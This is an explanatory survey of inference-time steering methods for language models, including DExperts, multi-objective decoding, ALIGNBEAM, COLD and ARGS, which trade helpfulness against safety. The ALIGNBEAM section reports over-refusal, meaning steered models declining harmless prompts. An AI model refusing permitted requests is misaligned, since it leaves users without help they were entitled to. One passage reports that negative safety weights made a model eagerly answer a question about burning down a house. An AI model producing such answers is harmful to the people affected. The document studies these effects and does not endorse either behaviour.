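# Balancing Conflicting Objectives When Steering a Language Model During Generation

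## How scores are added together during generation

Inference-time alignment, also called decoding-time alignment, is a family of methods for steering a language model while it generates text. Developers more often shape a model by training it further, which changes its internal parameters and has to be repeated when the goals change. Inference-time methods leave the original model, called the base model, unchanged. They use one or more scores, numbers that measure how well a piece of text meets some objective, to shift the choice of words. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) points out that a retrained model runs efficiently but leaves little room to adjust the goal afterwards, whereas a developer can reconfigure an inference-time add-on for each use.

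Most applications have several goals. Dialogue agents, for example, have to trade helpfulness against harmlessness, and different users want different mixtures (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*). The score for each objective usually comes from a reward model, which is trained on human or AI judgements to score a desired quality. A cost model scores harm, and its output counts against a reply. The simplest way to combine the scores is to multiply each by a weight and add the results.

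For example, suppose a user asks how burglars get past a common type of door lock, and only three replies are possible. The user may want to protect their own home or break into someone else's. Reply A is a full answer, with a helpfulness score of 1 and a safety score of 0. Reply B is a partial answer that describes the lock's weaknesses in general terms and scores 0.4 on both. Reply C is a refusal, with a helpfulness score of 0 and a safety score of 1. Without steering, the base model gives A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.2.

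### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. From the prompt and the text so far, the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, as Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, set out:

P(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

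Here z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation.

Because logits are exponentiated, adding to one multiplies that token's probability before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. If only two tokens are possible and their logits are 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. Adding 1 to the lower logit makes them equally likely. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Adding to a reply's log probability likewise multiplies the reply's probability before rescaling.

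### Where steering can act

The smallest unit at which to intervene is the next token, but a reward model scores only finished replies. The usual remedy is a value function, which estimates the final score from an unfinished reply. Mudgal and colleagues define it as the average final score over all the ways the base model might continue from that point. In the lock example, suppose A and B open with the same word and C opens with a different one. After the shared opening, the base model produces A five times for every three times it produces B. The value for helpfulness is therefore (0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4) / 0.8, or 0.775, and the value for safety is 0.15.

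Mudgal and colleagues train a separate model, a prefix scorer, to make this estimate. One of their methods samples many complete replies from the base model and trains the scorer to predict, at every position, the reply's final score. The other trains the scorer so that the value of an unfinished reply equals the average of the values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. During generation, the program multiplies each candidate token's value by a strength setting, multiplies the token's probability by the exponential of that number, and samples the next token in proportion to the results.

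Steering does not have to apply to every token. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) steers only the tokens where the base model is most uncertain about what comes next, on the grounds that these tokens set the direction of the reply. In its experiments, steering between 20% and 80% of tokens gave the best balance of alignment and efficiency.

A coarser method draws several alternatives for the next block of, say, 30 tokens from the base model, keeps the one with the highest value and continues from there. Best-of-N, which is coarser still, draws N complete replies, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. It needs no value function, since every reply it scores is finished, but the user has to wait for all N before seeing any text. Blockwise selection shortens the wait to one block, and Mudgal and colleagues used it to match best-of-N's scores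 with up to ten times fewer candidates. Tree-search methods, which *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) treats as a separate class, keep several partial replies and extend the promising ones.

All of these methods select from what the base model proposes, so they can do no better than its best proposal. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of sampling and uses gradients instead, which show how a small change to a draft would change its score. A gradient method repeatedly moves the draft a little in the direction that raises the combined score, often with some random noise. This is difficult because text is discrete, and there is no word a tenth of the way from "open" to "closed". Methods such as COLD therefore revise a continuous representation of the text and convert it to words at the end.

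### Energies and the tilted distribution

Much of this literature speaks of energies instead of scores. An energy is a score with the sign reversed, so that low energy means a good fit. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, define the probability of an output y with energy E(y) as

p(y) = exp(−E(y)) / Z

where Z, the normalising constant, is the sum of exp(−E) over every possible output. Take two such distributions, p₁ and p₂, and add their energies. Since exp(−(E₁ + E₂)) equals exp(−E₁) × exp(−E₂), the distribution that belongs to the summed energy is p₁ × p₂, rescaled to sum to one. Adding energies multiplies probabilities. With weights, the result is p₁ raised to the power w₁ times p₂ raised to the power w₂, so a weight above 1 sharpens the preferences of its component and a weight below 1 flattens them.

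No computer can calculate Z exactly, because it is a sum over all possible replies. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens. Ou (2022) notes in *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* that exact sampling from energy-based models is generally intractable. The methods in the previous section draw approximate samples without computing Z.

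Where should the base model come into the sum? Scores alone make a poor guide. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that if training does nothing but maximise the score, the model collapses into a degenerate distribution, with its variety gone. The standard cure is a charge for moving away from the base model. The size of the move is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(q‖π) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/π(y)), which is zero when the steered distribution q equals the base model π and positive otherwise. Write R(y) = Σ w_i r_i(y) for the weighted sum of the scores r_i, and let β be the strength of the KL penalty. The goal is to find the q that maximises

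J(q) = Σ q(y) R(y) − β KL(q‖π)

The solution takes three lines, which follow the derivation that Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, give for a single reward. Put both terms under one logarithm:

J(q) = −β Σ q(y) log [ q(y) / (π(y) exp(R(y)/β)) ]

Define p(y) = π(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z, with Z chosen so that p sums to one, and substitute:

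J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q‖p)

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when q = p. The best steered distribution is therefore

p(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(Σ w_i r_i(y) / β)

This is the tilted distribution, which multiplies the base model's probabilities by the exponential of the weighted scores and rescales the result. Only the ratios w_i/β matter, so doubling every weight has the same effect as halving the penalty. Korbak and Perez read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior belief and the scores as evidence. Dai and Du add that this reading is exact for several requirements at once when, given the reply, whether it meets one requirement is independent of whether it meets another, and each score is a log-probability. Reward model scores are seldom log-probabilities, and scores trained separately share no common scale. If helpfulness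 runs from −10 to 10 and safety from 0 to 1, equal weights give safety almost no influence.

In the lock example the scales do match. With both weights at 1 and β = 1, the calculation runs as follows.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Base probability | exp(weighted sum) | Product | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, full answer | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 1.36 | 53% |
| B, partial answer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.23 | 0.67 | 26% |
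| C, refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.72 | 0.54 | 21% |

The unsafe reply, A, is still the likeliest, and is even a little likelier than before. A and C have the same weighted sum, so the odds between them stay at the base model's five to two. With equal weights, the base model's preference therefore decides between A and C. Steering harder doesn't help: with β at 0.1, A rises to 68% because B falls to about 5%. Only a change in the relative weights can make C likelier than A. With safety at weight 2 and β back at 1, the probabilities of A, B and C become 35%, 26% and 39%.

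Best-of-N has no β, so N alone controls how strongly it selects for high totals. If safety has a weight of 1.01, C narrowly has the highest total, and best-of-N returns C whenever it appears among the draws. That happens 59% of the time with four draws and 97% with sixteen, while the tilted distribution at β = 1 still gives C about 21%. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a version that chooses among the N draws at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(R/β). This version approaches the tilted distribution as N grows, and the divergence between them shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Plain best-of-N has no such guarantee at a fixed N, and in a toy case with three outputs it stayed well short of the best attainable trade-off until N reached about 50. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) adds that the soft version never moves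 further from the base model than the tilted distribution does.

Token-by-token steering is also an approximation. The formula describes complete replies, and Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) note in *PoEM* that applying the same combination at each token does not in general give the same distribution.

### Products, averages and the veto

A distribution made by multiplying several models' probabilities and rescaling is called a product of experts. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who named it, contrasted it in *Products of Experts* (1999) with the more common mixture, which takes a weighted average of the probabilities and amounts to picking one model at random to produce the output. In a product, each expert can cover a single constraint. One of Hinton's illustrations is a sentence model in which one expert checks that the tenses agree and another checks that the verb agrees with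 its subject. A sentence that satisfies the first expert but fails the second gets a low probability in the product, whereas a mixture could still give it a higher one because the first expert rated it highly.

Suppose the base model gives reply A its usual 50%, and a second model, trained on safe text, gives A 0.1%, B 39.9% and C 60%. Averaging the two leaves A at about 25%, while multiplying them leaves it at 0.2%. Hinton (2013), in the lecture *Approximate inference in Energy-Based Models*, called this a veto. An expert that gives an output zero probability, which is infinite energy, removes it whatever probability the other experts give it, while a new component in a mixture can lower an output's probability only by taking some of the mixing share. Hinton also warned that a product must not contain overconfident experts, since one that wrongly gives a good output almost no probability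 can remove it. A safety expert that can block a dangerous reply this way will also block a harmless one that it wrongly scores low, which causes over-refusal, where the model declines requests it could have answered safely.

The safety score failed to veto A because a veto needs a very large energy, which a score between 0 and 1 cannot supply at an ordinary weight. At weight 1 and β = 1, the safety score can change the odds between two replies by at most a factor of e, about 2.7. Pushing A below 1% takes a safety weight of about 6.5, and at that weight the model refuses 95% of the time. Although a weighted sum of bounded scores is formally a product, in practice a high enough helpfulness score can outweigh a low safety score.

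### Conflict and the Pareto front

Two objectives, or two sets of weights, conflict on a request when the best reply under one is not the best under the other. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that as the KL penalty becomes small, a model tuned to one set of weights concentrates on the replies that are best under those weights. It therefore does worse than it could for anyone who would weigh the criteria differently, unless their weights put the same replies at the top.

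Some comparisons need no weights. One reply dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Yamashita and colleagues illustrate this with three programs and three tests. The first program passes tests one and two, the second passes only test three, and the third passes only test one. The first dominates the third, but ranking either of them against the second requires deciding how much each test matters. Using a weighted sum means making that decision, even if unintentionally. The outcomes that no other outcome dominates form the Pareto front, where no objective can improve without another getting worse.

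A, B and C are all on the front. A fourth reply scoring 0.3 on both objectives would not be, since B scores higher on both. Choosing between A and C by coin toss gives an average of 0.5 on each objective, which is better than B's 0.4, so B never has the highest weighted sum under any non-negative weights. With these base probabilities, B is never the most likely reply under the tilted distribution either. But a coin toss between a full answer and a refusal is a strange way to handle a borderline request, because half the time it gives the full answer to someone who may be a burglar. It therefore matters whether the front describes single replies or averages over many. Published fronts usually show averages. Shi and colleagues, for example, move the weight from one objective to the other in steps of 0.1 and plot the mean scores at each step.

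The mathematics does not determine which point on the front to prefer, and there are four competing views on how to choose. The first is that the user should decide, because people want different things. Shi and colleagues represent this view, and their multi-objective decoding accepts any weighting at the moment of use. The second is that the system should be as helpful as it can while keeping expected harm under a fixed limit, with the weight on safety set to whatever that requires. The third is that the system should protect the worst-served objective. Applied to each reply separately, this rule picks B, whose lower score is 0.4, over A and C, which each have a zero. The fourth and strictest view sets hard limits that no amount of helpfulness can offset. For example, a minimum safety score of 0.3 would rule out A and leave B and C.

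## Multiplying the predictions of several models

It is hard to train a model for every balance of objectives that users might ask for. With three objectives and weights in steps of 0.1, there are 66 possible weightings, and retraining on the weighted sum of the scores takes a separate run for each. Shi and colleagues point out that there are often fewer than five objectives, while users can want any balance among them. They therefore train one model per objective and combine the models' predictions during generation, so three training runs cover all 66 weightings and everything in between. The combination is a product of experts, and a method for making text less offensive had used the same arithmetic three years earlier.

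### DExperts

Language models of 2021, such as GPT-2, could turn an innocuous opening into abuse, and few researchers could afford to retrain the largest of them. Liu and colleagues left the large model alone and trained two helpers for it. One, the expert, learned from inoffensive online comments. The other, the anti-expert, learned from toxic ones. At each step all three models read the text so far and compute logits for the next token, which gives z for the base model, z⁺ for the expert and z⁻ for the anti-expert. The program then draws the next token from

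softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

where α sets the strength of the steering. In terms of probabilities, this multiplies the base model's P by (P⁺/P⁻) raised to the power α and rescales. Suppose the base model thinks a friendly word and an insult equally likely. The expert gives the friendly word 40% and the insult 5%, while the anti-expert gives them 10% and 40%. The ratio P⁺/P⁻ is 4 for the friendly word and 1/8 for the insult, so with α at 1 the friendly word becomes 32 times as likely as the insult. With α at 2 it becomes 1,024 times as likely.

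The ratio of two very small probabilities can be misleadingly large. If the base model gives a nonsensical token one chance in a million, the expert one in 100,000 and the anti-expert one in ten million, the ratio of expert to anti-expert is 100, and at α = 2 the token's probability rises to about 1%. DExperts avoids this by first discarding every token outside the base model's likely choices, so the expert and anti-expert can only reweight the tokens that remain.

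The main experiment used GPT-2 Large as the base model. The anti-expert was trained on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the human annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million that no annotator had marked as toxic. Each system then generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts, and Perspective API, a commercial classifier, rated their toxicity. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic. It also gives perplexity, which measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, so lower perplexity suggests more fluent writing. GeDi was the best earlier method in the comparison.

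| System | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Expert alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| Base model and anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts, small helpers | 11.8% | 38.2 |
| DExperts, large helpers | 12.8% | 32.4 |

The expert did little on its own, even though its training data contained no toxic comments. Its output resembles online comments, and so does the anti-expert's. Subtracting one from the other cancels much of this shared style and leaves mainly the difference in toxicity. Human raters found a smaller improvement than the classifier measured, probably because they compared single continuations, most of which were already harmless. They judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 10% more often than they judged it more toxic, and rated the two equally fluent.

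The helper models can be small, and they can come from a different developer than the base model. Liu and colleagues also steered a version of GPT-3 through an interface that showed them only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 51.5% to 11.1%. About 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training were enough to reduce GPT-2's toxicity to roughly GeDi's level.

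Raising α from 1.0 to 2.2 reduced toxicity but steadily worsened fluency, and Liu and colleagues chose 2.0 after examining this tradeoff. In a second experiment, they trained the expert on positive film reviews and the anti-expert on negative ones. At α = 3.2, the share of positive continuations of neutral prompts rose from 50% to 94%, while perplexity rose from 29 to 46. A negative α steered the text toward negative sentiment. They suggest that a practitioner or user could set α to suit the application, with a higher value for a cheerful advertisement than for a friendly chatbot. Using the anti-expert alone was much less effective in this experiment. It produced positive continuations of negative prompts only 4% of the time, compared with 36% when both models were used, so steering away from one quality does not reliably produce its opposite.

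### Multi-objective decoding

DExperts allows more than one expert, but the original paper does not test this. Multi-objective decoding (MOD; Shi et al., 2024) uses a separately trained model for each objective and gives each model a weight. Shi et al. also prove that the result is what a user who chose those weights would want.

The proof builds on the tilted distribution. Suppose that training has made model π_i the best possible for score r_i, given a KL penalty of strength β for leaving the base model π. Then

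π_i(y) = π(y) exp(r_i(y)/β) / Z_i

Raise each model to the power of its weight and multiply:

Π π_i(y)^w_i = π(y)^(Σ w_i) · exp(Σ w_i r_i(y)/β) / Π Z_i^w_i

If the weights sum to 1, the base model appears exactly once. The Z terms do not depend on the reply, so they vanish when the product is rescaled, leaving

π(y) · exp(Σ w_i r_i(y)/β)

This is the tilted distribution for the weighted sum of the scores, which is also the target of retraining on that sum. The program does not need the scores because each model's probabilities encode them.

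In the lock example, with β = 1, the two specialised models and two of their mixtures give these probabilities:

| Reply | Helpfulness model | Safety model | Equal weights | Safety weight 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, full answer | 68% | 34% | 51% | 42% |
| B, partial answer | 22% | 30% | 28% | 30% |
| C, refusal | 10% | 36% | 21% | 28% |

The mixtures' predictions lie between those of the individual models. Even with all the weight on safety, A keeps a 34% chance, because the β used in training fixed the safety model's strength. Weights that sum to 1 only divide the available steering between the objectives. Applying both objectives at full strength requires adding the base model back into the sum, using the logits z + Σ w_i(z_i − z), where the weights can have any total. This has the same form as DExperts, with the difference between two models' logits used as a score.

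The theorem requires every specialised model to be exactly optimal for its own score, and all of them to have started from the same base model with the same β. It also requires a penalty that, like the KL penalty, keeps every reply's probability above zero. Suppose there is no penalty, so the helpfulness model always gives the reply that scores highest for helpfulness, and the safety model always gives a different reply, the one that scores highest for safety. Of two other replies, one scores 0.5 on both objectives and the other scores 0 on both. Both models give these two replies zero probability, so combining their predictions cannot show which of the two is better.

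Real models are only approximately optimal, and Shi and colleagues bound how much this hurts the mixture. They assume that no reply's log-probability is off by more than L, and that no model, real or ideal, is further than C from the base model in KL divergence. The mixture then falls short of the best attainable J/β by at most 2·exp(C)·L. This bound is loose for long replies because errors add up over tokens. An error of 0.01 per token gives L = 2 for a 200-token reply, and with C = 1 the bound allows a shortfall of almost 11.

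In practice, MOD also departs from the formula by taking the token with the highest weighted product of probabilities at each step, instead of sampling whole replies from the product. Shi and colleagues concede that this approximation may degrade the output, since the product at each token differs from the product over whole replies. They prove that the complete reply with the highest product is the one to which the base model assigns the highest probability among all replies whose weighted score reaches some threshold. But that threshold is the winning reply's own weighted score, so the result guarantees no minimum level of safety. Always taking the most likely reply also makes the output change more abruptly as the weights change. In the lock example, the output would be A at every safety weight up to about 0.96, and C above that.

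### How MOD performed

Shi and colleagues mainly compared MOD with parameter merging, which averages the specialised models' parameters in the chosen proportions to make a single model. They trained three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. At equal weights, MOD's average score was 0.44 and merging's was 0.39, which is the 12.8% improvement they report. The percentage means little because reward model scores have no natural zero, and several in this experiment were negative. The specialised models scored between 1.6 and 1.9 on their own objectives, so a gap of 0.05 is small. MOD did better at seven of the ten mixed weightings, and merging did better at the two that most favoured helpfulness and at one other.

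The published scores also show that a specialist model can beat the mixture at the mixture's own weighting. With the three objectives weighted equally, the humour model alone averages 0.66 and the harmlessness model 0.47, both above MOD's 0.44. This is consistent with the theorem, whose optimum also depends on distance from the base model, and a mixture of models that pull in different directions may stay closer to that model. Whether this explains the result is unknown, because greedy decoding gives no distribution whose divergence can be measured.

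How well MOD did compared with retraining, which takes far more compute, varied by task. MOD generally did better at summarising Reddit posts, where the objectives were quality and faithfulness. It did slightly worse on a test of balancing helpfulness with safety, and worse at balancing harmlessness with humour.

Another experiment combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and the other for general quality. The theorem does not cover this combination, because the models did not share a starting point and the coding model was trained on examples rather than with a score. In the table, toxicity is the score on Toxigen, a test for hateful output, and lower is better. The weights are listed in the order coding, safety, general quality.

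| Model or mixture | Reasoning | Maths | Toxicity | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 49.1 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 41.7 |
| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0 | 26.2 |
| General-quality model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| Equal weights | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 22.0 |
| Weights 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 0.58 | 45.1 |

The last mixture brought toxicity close to zero and improved the other three measures by 7.9% to 33.3% over the coding model alone. The general-quality model was still better at maths, but the mixture beat all three models at both reasoning and coding. A mixture with equal weights was worse at coding than any of the three models. The weights matter a great deal, and nobody could have predicted the right ones from the objectives.

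Negative weights also work. On the test of helpfulness against safety, weights of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness lowered the harmlessness score from −8.3 to −14.9, and the model enthusiastically answered a question about burning down a house. Shi and colleagues rightly present this as evidence of control, but it also means that anyone who lets users choose the weights has to restrict the range.

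MOD remains a common baseline, for instance in *LLMdoctor* (2026). But *Swiss-Knife* (2026) found that MOD's replies scored 0.348 for quality, compared with 0.696 for the unsteered base model.

### Mixing models with different vocabularies

DExperts and MOD both add up logits token by token, so all the models must use the same tokenizer, which models from different developers usually do not. This matters for safety because adapting a model to medicine or finance often weakens its refusals, and the best available safe model may come from another family. *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes a way round the problem. It calls the specialised model the draft and the small, safety-trained model the anchor.

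At each step, the program takes the anchor's 50 most likely tokens, converts each to text and looks up that text in the draft's vocabulary. By default, it drops any token that corresponds to more than one draft token, which is about 12% of them when the models come from different families. For each remaining token, it computes α times the anchor's probability plus (1 − α) times the draft's, then rescales the results. Because this is an average rather than a product, a low probability from the anchor does not rule a token out unless the token falls outside the anchor's top 50. In DExperts, the base model supplies the candidates.

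The program mixes predictions only for the opening of the reply, normally six tokens. It starts three openings from the three best first tokens and extends each with the mixed probabilities. The draft model then completes all three alone, and a small language model picks the least harmful reply. Six tokens can be enough because the first few words largely determine whether a reply is a refusal. On the general-purpose model Llama-3.1-8B, with a higher α than usual, mixing three tokens raised the refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests, from 30.4% with the three openings alone to 92.7%.

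Across five drafts, with α at 0.5 and a 3-billion-parameter anchor, refusals rose from 38.1% to 91.5% on AdvBench and from 25.9% to 76.4% on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. The same anchor was nearly as effective on a 70-billion-parameter draft, raising AdvBench refusals from 16.4% to 87.3%. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 77.0% to 76.6% on school mathematics and from 13.1% to 12.7% on medical questions. But the accuracy tests used a milder setting, with one opening, no judge and a more permissive instruction to the anchor, so they do not measure how much accuracy is lost under the settings used in the safety tests.

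How often the system refuses harmless requests is a better indication of that downside. On Llama-3.1-8B, refusals rose from 11.0% to 22.3% on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look risky. On XSTest they rose from 5.6% to 40.0%, though some of those refusals may be correct because XSTest also contains unsafe prompts. The system still failed to refuse most disguised attacks. On WildJailbreak, which hides harmful requests in longer stories, the average refusal rate rose only from 19.5% to 21.0%.

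Raising the weight α from 0.10 to 0.25 and then 0.50 increased the combined refusal rate on AdvBench and HarmBench from 38% to 76% and then 91%, but raising it to 0.75 brought no further increase. A much cruder method, starting the reply with a refusal, did about as well as ALIGNBEAM on Llama-3.1-8B, with 97.7% on AdvBench and 23.7% on OR-Bench-Hard, compared with 94.4% and 22.3% for ALIGNBEAM. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from changing how replies begin, regardless of the method.

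The choice of anchor also matters. With another draft, a 0.5-billion-parameter anchor refused 62.8% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, while a 7-billion-parameter anchor from the same family refused 41.1%. Gan, Li and Luo, in *To Intervene or Not*, likewise find that guidance from aligned models varies drastically in effectiveness from one model to another.

### Advantages and costs

The main advantage of this approach is flexibility. A user can change the weights between requests without retraining and, with MOD, without running a reward model alongside. A developer can add an objective by training one more model, without changing the others. Small models can steer large ones, even when only the large model's output probabilities are available. When the theorem's conditions hold, the weights also have a definite meaning, because the mixture is the best distribution for exactly the weighted sum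 the user asked for.

During generation, every model has to be in memory and process every token. DExperts with large helpers took 0.33 seconds to generate 20 tokens, compared with 0.09 seconds for GPT-2 alone, and ALIGNBEAM in its standard setting was 4.6 to 6.6 times slower than the draft model alone. To reduce the memory burden, Shi and colleagues store each specialised model as a small set of changes to a shared base model, or spread the models over several machines.

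Retraining has also become a stronger alternative. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) object that methods such as MOD train only the specialists and combine them afterwards, so training never improves the mixtures themselves. They instead train a single model that reads the weights in its prompt, in a form such as "80% harmless, 20% helpful". Training concentrates on the weightings where the model currently performs worst. With up to three objectives, it matched or beat the methods that keep several models, after 8.95 GPU-hours of training, less than half of what any alternative tested needed. The user still chooses the weights, and only one model has to run. However, adding a fourth objective would mean training that model again, whereas multiplying predictions would require training only one new specialist.

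## Adding energy functions and reward models

DExperts and MOD require a language model that predicts the next token for each objective. Many useful scorers, such as sentiment classifiers, counts of required keywords and ordinary reward models, instead take in a text and return a number. The tilted distribution can use any such number. This strengthens the case for letting users choose the weights, since adding an objective requires only a scorer, and one is often already available. However, generating the text is difficult because these scorers judge whole texts.

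### COLD: revising a whole draft

Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, avoid the problem by drafting the whole text at once and then revising it. Their target distribution is

p(y) = exp(Σ λ_i f_i(y)) / Z

where f_i scores how well the text meets requirement i, and λ_i is the weight of that requirement. The energy E(y) is the weighted sum with its sign reversed. Fluency is one of the terms, so the base model enters as a scorer with a weight of its own.

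COLD's continuous version of the draft represents each position in the text as a list of logits, one for every token in the vocabulary, which softmax turns into a blend. A position can then be 90% "open" and 10% "closed". The language model reads the blend as an average of the two words' embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside the model. The program starts from the base model's own continuation and repeats the update

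ỹ⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ = ỹ⁽ⁿ⁾ − η ∇E(ỹ⁽ⁿ⁾) + ε⁽ⁿ⁾

Here ỹ is the blended draft, η is the step size, ∇E is the gradient of the energy and ε is random noise. This procedure is called Langevin dynamics. The gradient term moves every position towards lower energy at the same time. Without noise, the draft would move to the nearest low-energy text and stay there. With the right amount of noise and shrinking steps, the drafts end up distributed in proportion to exp(−E). Qin and colleagues ran 2,000 updates, reducing the noise from 1 to 0.01. The later updates have so little noise that they minimize the energy more than they sample, so the result is only roughly a draw from the target distribution.

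Converting the blend to text by taking the top token at each position often gives clumsy results, because the blend balances fluency against other terms. COLD instead has the language model list its k most likely next tokens and picks the one with the highest logit in the draft. Raising k from 2 to 100 lowered the grammar rating from 4.38 to 3.80 out of 5 and did not improve overall coherence.

Qin and colleagues tested COLD on GPT-2 XL with three tasks: writing a sentence that links the start and end of a story, rewriting an ending to fit a changed beginning, and writing a sentence that contains given keywords. The energy functions combined fluency with terms for keyword overlap, similarity to a reference text, and how well the draft leads into the text that follows it. They compared COLD with DeLorean, an earlier gradient method, on the first two tasks and with NeuroLogic, a search method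 built for keywords, on the third.

| Task | Measure | COLD | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking sentence | Overall coherence, out of 5 | 2.96 | 2.87 |
| Linking sentence | Grammar, out of 5 | 4.44 | 4.30 |
| Rewritten ending | Coherence with new beginning, out of 3 | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| Rewritten ending | Faithfulness to old ending, out of 3 | 1.82 | 1.81 |
| Keywords | Keywords included | 94.5% | 91.0% |
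| Keywords | Fluency, out of 3 | 2.07 | 2.53 |

These are modest gains on short texts, and none of the tasks involved safety. How Qin and colleagues set the weights is of more lasting interest. They tuned them on a development set, a sample of problems held back for the purpose. For the linking sentence, fluency received 0.5 in total, the lead into the ending 0.48, and keyword overlap 0.02. Yet removing keyword overlap lowered overall coherence the most, from 2.83 to 2.69 in a separate rating, while removing the term for the lead into the ending lowered it only to 2.77. The weights did not reflect how much each term mattered, a mismatch one would expect when scores are on different scales. Removing any one of the terms tested also improved grammar, as one would expect if the terms compete.

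### Mix and Match: editing without gradients

COLD can use only scorers that accept blended words and supply a gradient. A classifier behind a commercial interface usually does neither, and a word count has no gradient. *Mix and Match* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2022) removes both requirements by using only the scorers' outputs. Its energy is again a weighted sum. The fluency score comes from BERT, a model that fills in masked words. Other terms include sentiment and formality classifiers, two measures of distance from an original sentence and, for a task that makes fictional characters less passive, a count of verbs such as "pursue" and "achieve".

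The program masks one word of the current sentence X, draws a replacement from BERT's predictions, and computes the total energy of the edited sentence X′. It then accepts the edit with probability

min(1, [exp(−E(X′)) · p(old word)] / [exp(−E(X)) · p(new word)])

where p is BERT's probability for a word in the masked position. The constant Z cancels, so nobody has to compute it. The p terms correct for the fact that BERT proposes some words far more often than others. If BERT rates the old and new words as equally likely, an edit that lowers the energy always goes through. One that raises it by 1 goes through 37% of the time, and one that raises it by 3 goes through 5% of the time. These occasional steps uphill do the job of the noise in COLD.

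Mireshghallah and colleagues report that Mix and Match does better than several methods that need extra training, in both automatic and human evaluations. But it edits one word at a time, so it explores alternatives slowly. When Qin and colleagues tested it on rewriting endings, it scored higher than COLD for minimal editing (85 to 57) but lower for coherence with the new beginning (65 to 73). They think the sampler gets stuck close to the original ending.

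Both methods are too slow for a chat assistant. Mix and Match makes 8 to 15 passes over each sentence, so a 20-word sentence takes 160 to 300 proposals. Scoring the fluency of each proposal requires masking every position in turn. Using language models of similar size, Qin and colleagues measured 33.5 seconds per sample for Mix and Match and 22.7 seconds for COLD.

### Why reward models misjudge unfinished replies

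Writing from left to right is much faster, but the scores then have to guide choices before there is a complete text to judge. The obvious shortcut is to run an ordinary reward model on the unfinished reply. It works badly because of how developers train these models. The training data are pairs of complete replies to the same prompt, one preferred (y_w) and one rejected (y_l), and training minimises

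−log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l))

where σ converts the difference in scores into a probability. Only differences between finished replies enter this formula. Nothing in it determines the score of half a sentence, so the score is whatever the network happens to return for a kind of text it has never met. A good reply that breaks off after four words may simply score as a bad reply.

The choice of the next token should depend on where it may lead, which even a perfect score for the text so far would not measure. For example, "Burglars usually open this lock by" contains nothing harmful yet, although most of its likely continuations do, while "This lock is easy to pick, but" could still turn into a refusal. A value function estimates where the text may lead. This can also be measured directly by completing the reply several times for each candidate token and scoring the results, but that is slow. *GenARM*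 (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) reports that a method of this type took 131 seconds for 128 tokens.

### ARGS: scoring each candidate token

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, take the shortcut. At each step the program appends each of the k most likely tokens to the text so far, runs the reward model on each of the k results, and computes

s(v) = LM(v) + w · r(text so far + v)

where LM(v) is the base model's score for token v and w is the weight on the reward. It then takes the token with the highest total, or samples in proportion to exp(s/τ), where a higher temperature τ makes the choice more random. At w = 1.5, the setting in the main experiment, a token whose reward is higher by 2 can overcome a deficit of up to 3 in the base model's score.

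ARGS requires training only an ordinary reward model. Khanov and colleagues trained theirs on 112,000 comparisons, and it picked the preferred reply 74.6% of the time. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA as the base model, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.6% over always taking the most likely token, and GPT-4 rated its reply as better or equal in 64% of comparisons. Both figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the reward model that guided the generation also scored it, and the 64% includes ties. Against ordinary random sampling, ARGS won or tied in only 54% to 55% of comparisons.

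Raising w increased the average reward up to a point and then reduced it. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight favours short-term reward over the reply as a whole, which is consistent with the problem with unfinished text. Xu and colleagues later found that ARGS often produced gibberish as its replies grew longer.

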